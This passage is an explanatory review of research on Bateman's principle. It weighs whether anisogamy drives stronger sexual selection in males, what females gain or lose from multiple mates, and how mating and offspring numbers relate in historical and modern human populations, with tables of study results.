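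The choice of species could also have exaggerated the male bias. Siljestam and Martinossi-Allibert argue in *Anisogamy Does Not Always Promote the Evolution of Mating Competition Traits* that most of the species are laboratory favourites or were studied because of their conspicuous mating traits. The data include few animals that shed eggs and sperm into the sea, with only two estimates from echinoderms, the group that includes sea urchins. Fertilisation is often inefficient in such animals, and Lehtonen's models predict a smaller male advantage when it is. The sample therefore has the least data on the animals in which Bateman's principle is most likely to fail. Accounting for the family tree stops a heavily studied group from dominating the average, but it cannot make up for the lack of data on groups that hardly anyone has studied.

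It is also unclear how the method of counting mates affects the result. Most of the studies identified mates by parentage, which makes gradients too steep. Janicke and colleagues argue that this happens in both sexes and so need not distort the difference between them. In the junglefowl, however, it made the gap between the sexes look too large. But Fromonteil and colleagues write that the overestimate is especially well documented in females, in which case parentage counts would make the gap look too small. None of the studies experimentally changed the number of mates, so any of the gradients may be confounded.

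### Whether gamete size is the cause

The cross-species data do not establish that anisogamy causes stronger sexual selection in males. Every species in the data has eggs and sperm, so anything else that usually goes with being male could have produced the same result. Janicke and colleagues write that the pattern "must, by definition, be rooted in anisogamy", but the definition only determines which animals count as male. It does not explain why males differ from females in other ways. Janicke conceded in 2024 that the evidence is only correlational, and would ideally compare lineages in which anisogamy evolved independently.

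Some biologists have proposed an explanation that does not start from gametes at all. According to *A conceptual review of mate choice*, the ecologists Hubbell and Johnson offered the first alternative to the theory that parental investment makes one sex choosy and the other indiscriminate. Gowaty and Hubbell, in *Reproductive Decisions Under Ecological Constraints*, developed it into what they call the switch point theorem. An animal that meets a potential mate can accept or reject it. According to the theorem, the better choice depends on five things:

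- the animal's chance of surviving
- its chance of meeting a mate
- how long it must wait after one mating before the next
- how many potential mates the population contains
- how much the potential mates differ in the fitness they would bring

An animal that rarely meets a mate, for example, has more to lose by turning one down. The animal's sex is not one of the five conditions, so these models are often called gender-neutral. If these conditions are the same for males and females, the sexes should be equally choosy.

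Janicke and colleagues conclude that their results clearly rule out chance and environmental conditions as the whole explanation. The results do count against the idea that such conditions vary without regard to sex. If they did, females would be the more competitive sex in about half of all species, and Schärer and colleagues point out that such role reversal is an exception in nature. But the meta-analysis cannot rule out a gender-neutral model in which females in most species have to wait longer between matings, because that model can also produce a consistent male bias.

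It does not explain the longer wait. Schärer and colleagues argue that survival and the chance of meeting a mate, like waiting times in fruit flies, evolve under selection that differs between the sexes because of anisogamy. In their view, the gender-neutral simulations start from the sex differences that need explaining. The only general alternative they see is genetic drift, meaning random changes in gene frequencies, which would not push so many species in the same direction.

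Evidence from animals that change sex during their lives also suggests a link between gamete type and sex roles. When an individual switches from producing eggs to producing sperm, or the reverse, its colours, mating behaviour and defence of territory often change too. This is not a clean test, because these animals change sex when they reach a certain size, age or rank, any of which could also affect behaviour.

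The gender-neutral models are therefore more useful for explaining why an individual is choosy in one situation but not another than why the sexes differ in the same direction in most species.

### Comparing degrees of anisogamy

If anisogamy causes the male bias, the bias might be stronger in species where eggs and sperm differ more. Mokos, Scheuring and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Degree of anisogamy is unrelated to the intensity of sexual selection*. They used nearly the same species, removing the hermaphrodites and adding a starling, which left 64. They measured anisogamy in two ways, both relative to the parents' body mass. Gamete size bias compares the size of one sperm with that of one egg, and gametic investment bias compares the mass of the testes with that of a whole clutch of eggs.

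Neither measure predicted how much steeper the gradient was in males. The models explained almost none of the variation, and the estimated effect of gamete size bias on the sex difference in gradients was 0.00 (standard error 0.02, p = 0.85). Species with a larger difference in gamete size did have a stronger male bias in Is, as expected if anisogamy mattered, but this result was borderline (p = 0.05) and disappeared in a larger version of the data.

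That larger version contains many estimated values. Sperm length was missing for 36% of the species, testis mass for 48% and the gradient for 23%. Mokos and colleagues estimated the missing values from related species and the other traits, and reported that the method reproduced known values well. Without these estimates, each analysis had only 19 to 24 species. A simple correlation in 22 species has to exceed about 0.42 to be significant, so the original data can rule out a strong relation but not a weak one.

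The researchers concluded that their results called the first step of the Darwin-Bateman paradigm into question. In *The correlation between anisogamy and sexual selection intensity*, Lehtonen and Parker (2024) reply that the theory never predicted that sexual selection on males would keep getting stronger as the difference in gamete number grows. They accept that a difference leads to stronger selection on males, but argue that the effect soon reaches a ceiling.

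The formula from Lehtonen's nest model shows how soon this happens. The table gives the percentage by which a second mate would increase an individual's number of fertilisations. The calculation is for a population in which every female makes 10 eggs and everyone else has one partner, with the fertilisation efficiency that Lehtonen and Parker use (a = 0.1).

| Sperm per egg | Sperm left over once every egg has one | Female's gain from a second mate | Male's gain from a second mate |
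|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 50% | 24% | 72% |
| 5 | 80% | 1.5% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.01% | 100% |
| 100 | 99% | 0% | 100% |

In the top row the gametes are equal in number, so the two mating types are not yet male and female. At ten sperm per egg, males already gain almost the maximum from a second mate and females gain almost nothing, and adding more sperm makes no visible difference. In vertebrates a single ejaculate often contains more than a billion sperm, so nearly all animals are far above this ratio.

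Sperm size could still matter if it affected how much time males have to seek mates, but Lehtonen and Parker argue that it usually does not. If sperm evolve to half their former size, a male can make twice as many from the same material. He still needs about as long to replace what he has used, so he has no more time to find mates than before.

### A test in species with few sperm

Janicke reanalysed the combined data of the two teams, using 76 estimates from 48 species. Instead of the difference between the sexes, he looked at the gradient of each sex separately. The difference can mislead, since it is small both when neither sex gains from extra mates and when both gain a great deal. He expressed each gradient as a correlation between number of mates and number of offspring:

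| | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.657 | 0.378 |
| Share of variance in offspring number that goes with number of mates | 43% | 14% |
| Effect of gamete size bias on the correlation (p) | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Effect of gametic investment bias on the correlation (p) | 0.42 | 0.29 |

The correlation was significantly stronger in males (p < 0.001), but the degree of anisogamy did not predict it in either sex. The relative Bateman gradient is a slope, equal to the correlation multiplied by √(I/Is). Combining these correlations with the 2016 averages for I and Is gives a relative gradient a little over twice as steep in males as in females. This figure is rough because the averages come from different sets of species. The reanalysis does not independently confirm the 2016 result, because it uses a subset of the same species.

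The absence of a relation is consistent with the ceiling that Lehtonen and Parker describe, but also with gamete numbers having no effect on sexual selection. To distinguish the two, researchers need species with few sperm per egg, where the theory predicts a relation. Such species are rare, but some fruit flies make giant sperm and therefore very few of them. In a laboratory study of four *Drosophila* species, Bjork and Pitnick (2006) found that sexual selection varied with the degree of anisogamy. This is the best comparative evidence for the gamete explanation, although four related species are a small sample from which to generalize to all animals.

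Mokos, Scheuring and colleagues (2024) accept in their reply, *Anisogamy and sex roles*, that a ceiling may explain their result, as they had suggested in 2021. They add that other models predict different relations between anisogamy and sex roles, and that biologists do not yet know which model is most realistic. They now describe the number and size of gametes as important but not sufficient to explain the variety of sex roles.

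### From spare sperm to competition

A steeper gradient means that males gain more from extra mates, but it does not show that they will evolve to compete for them, because competing takes energy they could use for something else. Henshaw, Jones and Schärer note in *Anisogamy explains why males benefit more from additional matings* (2022) that animals in Lehtonen's models get extra mates without effort or risk, as if an experimenter had supplied them. In nature an animal has to search, court or fight for mates, so a measured gradient reflects what animals lose in getting mates as well as what they gain. The models also leave out care by fathers.

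Gamete numbers can help to explain why males would put more energy into competing for mates. Suppose a male with 1,000 sperm is alone with a female who has 10 eggs. If he makes half as many sperm and uses the energy to find her sooner, he still has 500 sperm for 10 eggs, whereas she would lose half her young if she made half as many eggs. Males can therefore often divert resources from gametes to competition with less loss of offspring than females can. Lehtonen, Parker and Schärer modeled this argument mathematically in *Why anisogamy drives ancestral sex roles* (2016) and found that it holds even if no animal of either sex mates more than once. Competition between sperm weakens the effect, because a male with rivals needs more sperm.

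The argument depends on the assumption that nearly all eggs get fertilised, which Siljestam and Martinossi-Allibert dropped. They modelled sea animals that stay in one place and release their gametes into the water, as the first animals with eggs and sperm probably did. Their simulated populations begin with gametes of equal size. Each individual divides a fixed budget between making gametes and a trait that helps those gametes find partners. The trait can be faster swimming, or something that makes a gamete easier to run into, such as a jelly coat or a chemical that attracts other gametes.

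When gametes were dense in the water and eggs and sperm evolved, males always invested more in the competitive trait. At intermediate densities, either sex could invest more. For example, a female whose eggs have larger jelly coats can catch sperm that would otherwise reach another female's eggs. When gametes were very sparse, the trait mostly helped gametes meet and usually took little from rivals.

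The kind of trait also mattered. If small gametes needed less investment than large ones to gain speed, males invested in it at every density where eggs and sperm evolved. The model shows that anisogamy need not lead to more competition among males, but it covers only traits of gametes drifting in the sea. It is less relevant to animals that copulate, in which severe sperm shortages are probably rare.

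### Care of the young

Which sex cares for the young predicts the size of the male bias much better than the degree of anisogamy does. Janicke and colleagues grouped species by whether females, males, both or neither provide care. This grouping accounted for about a third of the variation in the gradient difference (pseudo-R² of 0.32), 20% for I and 15% for Is. Males were under stronger sexual selection in species where only females provide care.

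Mokos and colleagues scored parental care on a five-point scale, from female-only to male-only, in the 37 species that provide it. Care was the only trait they tested that consistently predicted the sex difference in selection. With missing values filled in, their estimates imply that the opportunity for selection (I) is more than four times as large in males as in females where only females provide care, and about three quarters as large where only males do. Without the filled-in values, the link between care and the Bateman gradient was not significant.

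Trivers's theory predicts this link, since the sex that provides more parental care has fewer members available to mate. Lehtonen and Parker argue that care takes far more time than making eggs or sperm, so it has a much larger effect on how many males and females are looking for mates at any given time.

Competition for mates can also affect how much care parents provide. In the models of *Coevolution of parental investment and sexually selected traits drives sex-role divergence*, animals gain less from caring when they face stronger sexual selection or are less certain that the young are theirs. A male with good prospects of another mating loses more by staying to care for young. A correlation across species between care and sexual selection cannot show which came first, and the two may reinforce each other. Differences in care also cannot fully explain why sexual selection is stronger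 in males, because this is true even in some species where neither parent provides care.

Sex roles can also shift within a population. Mokos and colleagues cite katydids and gobies whose courtship changes over time without any apparent change in anisogamy, the difference in size between eggs and sperm. Anisogamy alone cannot explain these shifts, which depend more on conditions such as food and the number of available mates.

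## What females gain from extra mates

Bateman's principle says that an extra mate adds more offspring for a male than for a female. Many readers of Trivers's summary took away the stronger claim that a female needs only one mate. In Quanta Magazine's *Mating Contests Among Females, Long Ignored, May Shape Evolution*, the biologist Jonathan Henshaw agrees that males gain more in the vast majority of species. But he says it is easy to slide from there to the idea that females gain nothing from extra mates, and "then you've kind of gone too far".

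In *Examining the interplay between sexual conflict, social networks, and polyandry*, Yan (2024) describes Bateman's reasoning that access to eggs usually limits how many offspring a male has, while food and other resources usually limit how many a female has. On this reasoning, the best number of matings tends to be higher for males, but it could still be well above one for females.

### Gradients from 77 species

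If one mate were enough, then among females that had mated, those with more mates would have no more offspring than those with fewer. To test this, Fromonteil and colleagues took the female gradients from the 2016 meta-analysis of both sexes and searched for newer ones. Their search returned 1,974 records, which yielded 30 studies with usable data. With eight unpublished estimates from two beetle species, they had 120 gradients from 84 studies of 77 species.

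Nearly 40% of the gradients were not on a relative scale, so the researchers converted all of them to correlations between number of mates and number of offspring:

| Estimates included | Species | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77 | 0.38 | 0.14 to 0.61 |
| Mates counted by parentage | 56 | 0.50 | 0.29 to 0.70 |
| Matings observed | 24 | 0.23 | 0.05 to 0.40 |
| Unmated females included | 42 | 0.43 | 0.15 to 0.69 |
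| Unmated females left out | 58 | 0.33 | 0.14 to 0.51 |
| Species where most females have several mates | 61 | 0.41 | 0.15 to 0.66 |
| Species where most females have one mate | 16 | 0.22 | −0.02 to 0.45 |

When matings are observed, number of mates accounts for only about 5% of the variation in offspring number among females, compared with 14% overall, but the correlation is still above zero. It also stays above zero when unmated females are excluded, so the gain does not come only from mating at least once.

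However, the table makes these two corrections separately, so the figure for observed matings may still include some of the benefit of a first mating. Of the 43 estimates based on observation, 15 counted copulations rather than partners, so a female that mated five times with the same male would score five.

Fromonteil and colleagues also found that females gain more in species with more polyandry. They argue that polyandry evolves because it benefits females, and that their result refutes two other explanations. One is "convenience polyandry", in which a female accepts extra males because resisting them would be worse for her. The other is that genes for frequent mating spread because they help males, and females inherit them too.

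"Refutes" is too strong, because the causation could run the other way. Females that mate often for any reason may evolve ways to benefit from it. Part of the pattern could also be statistical, because a correlation shrinks when one of its variables hardly varies. Suppose females average 10 offspring with one mate and 12 with two, with a standard deviation of 3 in each group. If half the females have two mates, the correlation is 0.32. If only 5% do, it is 0.14, although a second mate still adds two offspring on average. In the studies that reported a relative gradient, the correlation followed the slope closely (R² = 0.84), which limits how much of the pattern this statistical effect can explain.

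### Why it helps to assign the mates

Most of these gradients come from studies that did not control the number of mates, so they may be confounded, for example by a male preference for fertile females. A study of house mice shows how hard it can be to tell cause from effect in such cases. *Environmental quality shapes the fitness payoffs of multiple paternity* (Darmis and Guenther, 2025) followed 202 females that mated freely in four large enclosures. On the poorer of two diets, litters with several fathers were larger at weaning than litters with one. Mating with several males may have protected the pups, since male mice sometimes kill young and may spare those that could be their own.

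But as with other parentage counts, a larger litter is also more likely to reveal a second father. This effect should arise on both diets, so it does not easily explain why litter size did not differ on the richer diet.

Confounding can also hide a benefit. *Facultative polyandry under heat stress and the evolutionary potential for climate-driven shifts* reports that females were more likely to mate again if their first mate was sterile or gave them few offspring. In a free-mating group, these females would have two mates but few or no offspring from the first, so comparing them with females that mated once would underestimate the benefit of a second mate.

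Assigning mates at random avoids these problems. Females with many eggs and females with few are then equally likely to get extra males, and males cannot choose the more fertile ones. Any difference in offspring must come from the matings or from chance.

Hooks and Burgess (2025), in *Experimental Manipulation of Polyandry in a Marine Gastropod*, controlled how many males mated with each female in the Florida crown conch, a sea snail. In the wild, the young in a single egg capsule can have as many as 19 fathers. In the larger of two experiments, 26 females mated with one male and 27 with at least four. The females with more mates had no more offspring, and their offspring were no larger, so one mate seems to be enough for this species, at least up to hatching.

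### How extra mates can help

The simplest benefit is insurance against a sterile male. In *An empirical test of the bet-hedging polyandry hypothesis*, researchers used gamma rays to sterilise one in five of a population of male red flour beetles, then gave each female either one or five of these males. A female with one mate had a 20% chance of leaving no young. With five mates, the chance that all were sterile was about 1 in 3,000. Females with five males also hatched a larger share of their eggs. The size of this benefit depends on how common sterile males are, which the researchers set themselves.

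Some male insects give females food when they mate. A male bushcricket, for example, transfers an edible mass along with his sperm. *Weighing costs and benefits of mating in bushcrickets* reports that multiple mating can raise egg and offspring production by 35 to 85% in insects whose males feed their mates.

*Nuptial gifts fail to resolve a sexual conflict in an insect* found that extra ejaculates shortened females' lives, while extra food made no detectable difference to lifespan. Females that received three ejaculates lived for an average of 75 days after their first mating, compared with 84 days for females that received one. Females that received one ejaculate but ate three food gifts lived for an average of 84.5 days.

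Extra mates may also help to raise the young. A female dunnock, a small songbird, sometimes breeds with two males, and both may feed her chicks. *Breeding Biology and Variable Mating System of a Population of Introduced Dunnocks* found that, in a New Zealand population, females with several males hatched a slightly larger share of their eggs than females with one (d = 0.37). This is weak evidence that extra males help to raise the young, because eggs hatch before the males can feed any chicks.

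Having several fathers also makes a brood more genetically varied, which might help some of the young survive if conditions change. The benefits measured so far are small. A review of many species by Mautz, in *Sexual selection in animals*, found small improvements in clutch production, fertility and hatching. *Bet hedging via multiple mating* applied a simulation to 49 sets of published data and found little advantage in spreading the risk over several fathers. In the crown conch, young with several fathers varied more in size, but nobody knows whether this helped them after hatching.

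### How extra mates can harm

Male bed bugs injure females when they mate, piercing the female's abdomen and injecting sperm through the wound. Yan, Dobbin and Dukas (2024), in *Sexual conflict and sexual networks in bed bugs*, let males inseminate each of 19 females daily and each of another 19 once a week. On the other six days, each female in the weekly group met a male whose copulatory organ the researchers had glued down, so that both groups faced a similar amount of pursuit.

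The last of the daily females died on day 77, when 68% of the weekly females were still alive. By then the weekly females had produced over 50% more offspring. The daily rate was realistic, because females in a roomier arena with places to hide had mated 0.89 times a day on average. But even the weekly females could mate up to 11 times during the experiment, so the result shows that very frequent mating is harmful but provides little evidence about the value of a second mate.

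Males can also harm females by pursuing them. *Evolutionary Consequences of Male Driven Sexual Selection and Sex-Biased Fitness Modifications* describes an experiment in which female fruit flies that met males only once lived longer but had fewer offspring than females that met males every three days or lived with them continuously. The males both courted and mated with the females, so the experiment cannot separate the harm of harassment from the harm of mating.

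Each new partner may also carry an infection. *Agent-based modelling reveals feedback loops and non-linearity* simulates how mating systems and disease affect each other, and its results suggest that even a small harm could matter. When the harm from each mating exceeded its benefit by two percentage points, polyandry disappeared in less than 200 years from a simulated population of animals that live about 15 years. The researchers chose the level of harm, so the model does not show how much harm infections do in real animals.

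### What 166 studies of arthropods found

In *The adaptive significance of polyandry*, Yan, Dobbin and colleagues (2026) combined 166 studies of 127 species of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, to weigh the gains against the losses. The studies compared females that mated with fewer males to females that mated with more. The team chose them from 424 papers that it read in depth (*Data and code from: The adaptive significance of polyandry*, 2026).

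Females that mated with more males generally produced more eggs or young but died sooner. The net benefit was small, and the gain in fecundity was no longer clear once females mated with more than two males. The bed bug paper cites two earlier meta-analyses that reported net gains as high as 30 to 70%.

Differences in method may explain part of this gap. Studies that followed females for only part of their lives found larger benefits than studies of whole lifetimes. A short study counts the extra eggs a female lays early on but can miss the eggs she never lays because she dies sooner.

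Polyandry also looked less beneficial when researchers housed females and males together continuously. Females in such experiments can't escape harassment, so the harm it does reduces the measured benefit of extra matings. In the wild, females may have more room to get away.

When females had some control over how often they mated, polyandry appeared to do them less harm. Yan and colleagues treat this as a bias, because the females that accept many males may be the healthiest, so the groups compared would not be similar. Alternatively, control may let females avoid the most harmful matings. In that case, experiments that impose a mating rate better isolate the effect of mating but may overstate the harm to females that are free to refuse.

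Females benefited more from polyandry in species whose males give nuptial gifts, as expected if food limits how many eggs a female can lay.

An experiment on the species Bateman studied, *Drosophila melanogaster*, avoided several of these problems. In *Optimal polyandry in fruit flies* (2024), researchers gave females the chance to mate every eight days, every four days or every other day, and controlled their exposure to harassment. Females that could mate every other day had the highest lifetime fitness, followed by those that could mate every four days, and the researchers detected no loss of lifespan. Bateman's short trials would have ended before a female on the eight-day schedule had her second chance to mate.

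These flies may have gained from additional matings rather than from different partners. *No evidence that polyandry benefits females in Drosophila melanogaster* (Brown, Bjork and colleagues, 2004) compared females that mated with several males to females that mated repeatedly with the same one, and found no difference in average fitness. A fresh supply of sperm could explain both results. If so, a second male is useful to a female only if she can't keep mating with a fertile partner, for example because her first mate has gone or has run out of sperm.

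### Which claim survives

The claim that one mate is enough for a female is wrong as a general rule. The average female gradient is positive, and the fruit-fly experiment shows that a positive gradient does not always arise because males choose fertile females. One mate may still be enough in some species, such as the crown conch, and the small net benefit in arthropods suggests that females often gain little after the second male.

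These findings are compatible with the weaker claim that males gain more from extra mates than females do. The experiments varied the number of mates only for females, so they cannot show which sex gains more. In the studies that measured both sexes, the number of offspring depended more strongly on the number of mates for males than for females.

A positive female gradient also does not mean that females compete for mates as males do. Fromonteil and colleagues point out that if males gain even more from each mating, willing males may not be scarce. Females could then benefit from several mates without evolving weapons or ornaments to win them.

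## Mates and children in human populations

Bateman suggested that men's eagerness and women's choosiness might be a relic of human evolution, but he had no data on people. Researchers can now use marriage and birth records to make the same calculations for humans as for flies and birds. These calculations show that the number of children usually varies somewhat more among men than among women. Whether extra partners bring men extra children depends on the society and on what researchers count as a partner.

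### What counts as a mate

Demographers can't watch people mate, so they count marriages, cohabiting partners or people who have children together.

The number of marriages is a reasonable measure of the number of mates where almost all births happen within marriage. *Natural and sexual selection in a monogamous historical human population* (Courtiol, Pettay and colleagues, 2012) used it for Finland in the 18th and 19th centuries, when births outside marriage were rare. It works less well in Finland today, where many couples live together unmarried and some marry because they want or expect a child. The number of marriages then depends partly on the number of children, much as it does in animals when mates are counted from the parentage of offspring.

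In *A matter of time*, Andersson, Jalovaara and colleagues (2023) counted a man and a woman as partners if they shared an address for more than 90 days, unless they were close relatives or at least 20 years apart in age. This must include some flatmates. It also leaves out partners who never lived together, but fewer than 5% of births in Finland occur outside cohabitation and marriage.

Among the Pimbwe, a farming people of western Tanzania, a couple marries by moving in together. *Serial Monogamy as Polygyny or Polyandry* (Borgerhoff Mulder, 2009) reports that a pregnancy often prompts the move, so here too children can lead to marriage as well as result from it.

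A society's official marriage system is a poor guide to how many partners people have. About 83% of societies allow polygyny, in which a man has several wives at once, but Brown and colleagues note that it is rare in roughly half of them. The official system also doesn't show how many husbands a woman has one after another.

Serial marriage, in which people divorce or lose a spouse and marry again, makes the number of mates harder to interpret. A man who has two wives in succession, for three years each, has as many mates as a man who has two wives at the same time for 20 years. But the first man has six years of marriage and the second has 40, if the years with each wife count separately. A man who has one wife for 20 years has fewer mates than either, but more years of marriage than the first. Borgerhoff Mulder and Ross (2019), in *Unpacking mating success and testing Bateman’s principles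 in a human population*, argue that researchers should measure both the number of spouses and the years spent with them.

Anthropologists have often treated serial marriage as polygyny spread over time, because a man who remarries a younger woman can have children during more than one woman's fertile years. But a woman who remarries also has more than one partner.

### Finland before industrialisation

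Courtiol and colleagues used church records to follow 5,923 people born between 1760 and 1849 in four Finnish parishes. The church forbade divorce, so only widows and widowers could remarry. Of those who married, 19% of men and 14% of women remarried.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Survived to age 15 | 54% | 57% |
| Married, among survivors | 82% | 88% |
| Opportunity for selection (I), everyone born | 2.52 | 2.03 |
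| Opportunity for selection (I), parents only | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Relative Bateman gradient, married people only | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 95% interval for that gradient | 0.22 to 0.46 | −0.04 to 0.20 |

All three of Bateman's principles held. Among people who survived to 15, the opportunity for sexual selection (Is) was 62% higher in men. The relative Bateman gradient, including people who never married, was 24% higher in men, which implies values of roughly 0.72 for men and 0.58 for women. Most of this gradient reflects the difference between marrying and not marrying. Among married people, a second marriage was associated with about 1.3 more children for a man and 0.3 more for a woman.

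Age explains much of this difference. Of the women who remarried, 42% were past 41, the median age at which women in this population stopped having children. Only 20% of the men who remarried chose a wife past 41. The men's advantage therefore came from being able to have children for longer, and it can be explained without assuming they were more eager to remarry. Men also had to live long enough to remarry, so some of the slope may come from comparing long-lived men with men who died young.

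Counting births may also overstate men's gains in long-term reproductive success. Pettay, Rotkirch and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of remarriage after widowhood on long-term fitness*, point out that having several mates can increase the number of offspring while reducing their quality. *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing* cites earlier research finding that remarriage in pre-industrial Finland gave men more children but not more grandchildren.

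Competition for mates accounted for a fairly small part of the variation. Differences in the number of marriages among survivors made up 14.5% of I, compared with 35% for survival to age 15 and 27% for the number of children per spouse.

### Finland today

Andersson and colleagues used national registers to study all 219,086 people who were born in Finland between 1969 and 1972, had lived there since the year they turned 18 and were still alive in 2018. They counted each person's partners and children up to the age of 46. Few men have children later than that. In a slightly older group, fewer than 1.5% of the births to men by age 55 came after age 46.

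Across the whole population, people with more partners had more children, and the standardised slope was steeper for men (0.157) than for women (0.061). But about 8% of people had never lived with a partner, and few of them had children. When Andersson and colleagues left them out, men and women with more partners had fewer children. The positive slope therefore reflected the difference between people who had never lived with a partner and those who had, as it can in animal studies that include unmated individuals.

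The pattern also depended on income:

| Five or more partners compared with one | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | Almost 0.5 more children | No difference |
| Richest quarter | About 0.5 fewer children | About 0.5 fewer children |

Men in the poorest quarter were the only group in which those with several partners had more children than those with one. Men also varied more than women at low incomes. Around the 25th percentile of income, I was 1.71 for men and 0.68 for women. In the poorest quarter, Is was about 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. Among better-off Finns, it was slightly lower for men (0.60) than for women (0.68).

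Time spent with partners predicted the number of children more consistently than the number of partners did. People who spent more years with partners had more children, especially men, and this was true at every income level. Once Andersson and colleagues controlled for those years, the number of partners no longer made a difference. This suggests why the poorest men are an exception. Their relationships tend to be short, so finding a new partner may be their main way to spend more years in a relationship. A richer man who changes partners may lose years he would otherwise have spent with the first.

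The causation could also run from children to partners, because couples without children may separate more readily and so have more partners. Family life could also have affected income, as well as the reverse, because the researchers measured income between the ages of 44 and 46, after most people had finished having children.

Andersson and colleagues cite earlier surveys from Sweden and the United States that found a stronger link in men between number of partners and number of children. Those surveys included fewer people and had less reliable information about men's children. The registers avoid both problems, but they cover a country with contraception, easy divorce and an average of about 1.8 children per person. The effect of an extra partner on the number of children may be very different where people do not limit births.

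### The Pimbwe of Tanzania

Pimbwe women and men can both start a divorce, in contrast to the Finns of the 18th century. Borgerhoff Mulder first studied 138 men and 154 women aged over 45 in one village. She measured reproductive success as the number of children who lived to the age of five, since few children die after that age.

Women who had married three or more times had more surviving children than other women, while men who had married that often had fewer than other men. The difference between the sexes was statistically significant, but it was based on only 20 women and 21 men with three or more spouses. Men varied more than women in number of births (a variance of 16.2 against 11.3), but not significantly more in number of surviving children (9.0 against 7.3).

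Character may explain part of the pattern. Borgerhoff Mulder asked groups of village women to rate how hard their neighbours worked and how much they drank. Men with several marriages were more often rated "lazy", while women with several marriages were more often rated hardworking. The men with the most marriages also tended to be heavy drinkers. Hard work could help a woman both to raise children and to leave a bad husband, even if changing husbands did not benefit her children.

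Ten years later, Borgerhoff Mulder and Ross analysed a larger set of records from the same village, collected over 20 years. They adjusted each year of marriage for the ages of both spouses, since a year with a partner of 25 usually leads to more births than a year with a partner of 60. Their main results cover 447 men and 627 women who had been married for at least a year. They are elasticities, which give the approximate percentage change in surviving children for each 1% increase in spouses or in adjusted years of marriage:

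| | Men (90% interval) | Women (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **Each measure alone** | | |
| Number of spouses | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.17) | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| Years of marriage | 0.94 (0.84 to 1.05) | 0.56 (0.45 to 0.67) |
| **Both measures together** | | |
| Number of spouses | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.02) | 0.10 (0 to 0.18) |
| Years of marriage | 0.98 (0.87 to 1.10) | 0.57 (0.46 to 0.68) |

Years of marriage strongly predicted the number of surviving children, more so for men than for women, while the number of spouses alone predicted almost nothing for either sex. For the same total years of marriage, a man who split those years between two wives had about 8% fewer surviving children than a man with one wife, while a woman who split them between two husbands had about 7% more than a woman with one.

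This result does not reverse Bateman's principle, because a man with two wives at once also doubles his years of marriage. By the same estimates, he would have about 80% more surviving children than a man with one wife for the same period. Borgerhoff Mulder and Ross accept that additional wives can benefit Pimbwe men as long as the men do not lose time with a partner. Their results are evidence against the idea that men benefit from changing wives often, and they cast doubt on whether counting spouses is a good way to measure mating success in humans.

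Years of marriage also have a drawback as a test of Bateman's idea, which concerned the number of mates. People who spend longer with a fertile partner would be expected to have more children. The sex difference is more informative. A man can still have children with a younger wife at an age when a woman no longer can.

Women may gain from changing husbands because some husbands provide much more than others. *Little evidence that nonmonogamous family structures are detrimental to children's well-being* argues that divorce can free a woman from an unemployed husband who depends on her. Former in-laws may also continue to help with the children. Borgerhoff Mulder and Ross prefer explanations of this kind, but acknowledge that particularly fertile women may attract more husbands.

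The gain to men is clearer among the Arsi Oromo of Ethiopia, who farm and keep cattle. Page and Hassan's *Marriage types* reports that men there had on average two more children for each additional wife. Among women, first wives had 5.3 surviving children, compared with 3.6 for women whose husbands had no other wife, 3.1 for second wives and 1.7 for third wives. First wives had married younger and had spent years as the only wife of a high-status man, so the comparison doesn't show that sharing a husband benefited them. The men's gain may be confounded too, since wealth could help a man both marry again and keep his children alive.

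### Variation in 18 populations

Brown and colleagues compiled data on how many children men and women had in 18 populations. The variance in men's number of children ranged from 0.79 to 4.75 times the variance in women's, with a median of about 1.7. The ratio averaged 1.1 in the six monogamous populations, where it did not differ significantly from 1, and 2.7 in the nine polygynous ones. Brown and colleagues concluded that humans have no single pattern of sex roles.

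One weakness of these ratios is that men and women in the samples often had different average numbers of children. Dogon men in Mali averaged 6.1 children and Dogon women 3.2, so the samples cannot include all the parents of the same set of children. The men's higher average also makes the number of children look more unequal among men.

The opportunity for selection (I) allows for this. Brown and colleagues also published ratios for I, but most of them match the variance divided by the mean, not by its square. The last column below uses the square, calculated from their rounded figures:

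| Population | Marriage system | Average children, men / women | Male variance ÷ female variance | Male I ÷ female I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1745–1900 | Monogamy | 3.4 / 3.5 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Pitcairn Island | Monogamy | 4.6 / 4.7 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Pimbwe, Tanzania | Serial monogamy | 6.0 / 6.1 | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| United States | Monogamy | 2.0 / 2.0 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| Aka, Central African Republic | Polygyny | 6.3 / 6.2 | 1.66 | 1.60 |
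| Hadza, Tanzania | Polygyny | 4.3 / 3.6 | 1.93 | 1.35 |
| Xavante, Brazil | Polygyny | 3.6 / 3.6 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Kipsigis, Kenya | Polygyny | 10.9 / 6.6 | 4.18 | 1.52 |
| Ache, Paraguay | Serial monogamy | 6.4 / 7.8 | 4.22 | 6.2 |
| Dogon, Mali | Polygyny | 6.1 / 3.2 | 4.75 | 1.28 |

The Dogon go from the most extreme case to an ordinary one. Across all 18 populations, the median ratio for I is about 1.4, and 15 of the ratios are above 1. Polygynous populations still have a higher average ratio than monogamous ones, but the gap is narrower, at 1.6 against 1.2. The 2016 meta-analysis of 66 animal species implied an average ratio of about 2.4, so the male bias in humans seems modest by comparison.

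Estimates of the sex difference depend as much on whom researchers include as on how they calculate. Courtiol and colleagues point out that the low Finnish figure comes from a sample of parents only. Their own data also show no male bias among parents, but when they include everyone born, I is 24% higher in males. Much of the difference between the sexes comes from men who never have children, whom a sample of parents excludes.

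### Humans among other mammals

Ross, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, made a much larger comparison, using records of 80,223 people in 90 societies and data on 49 other mammal species. They measured reproductive skew, which is how unequally members of one sex share reproduction. Their index is zero when numbers of offspring differ only as much as chance would produce if everyone had the same prospects. Unlike the index *I*, it also allows for some people in a sample having had less time to have children.

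Reproductive inequality was lower among men than among males of most other mammals, and about the same among women as among other female mammals. The difference between the sexes was also smaller in humans, but humans were within the mammalian range on all these measures.

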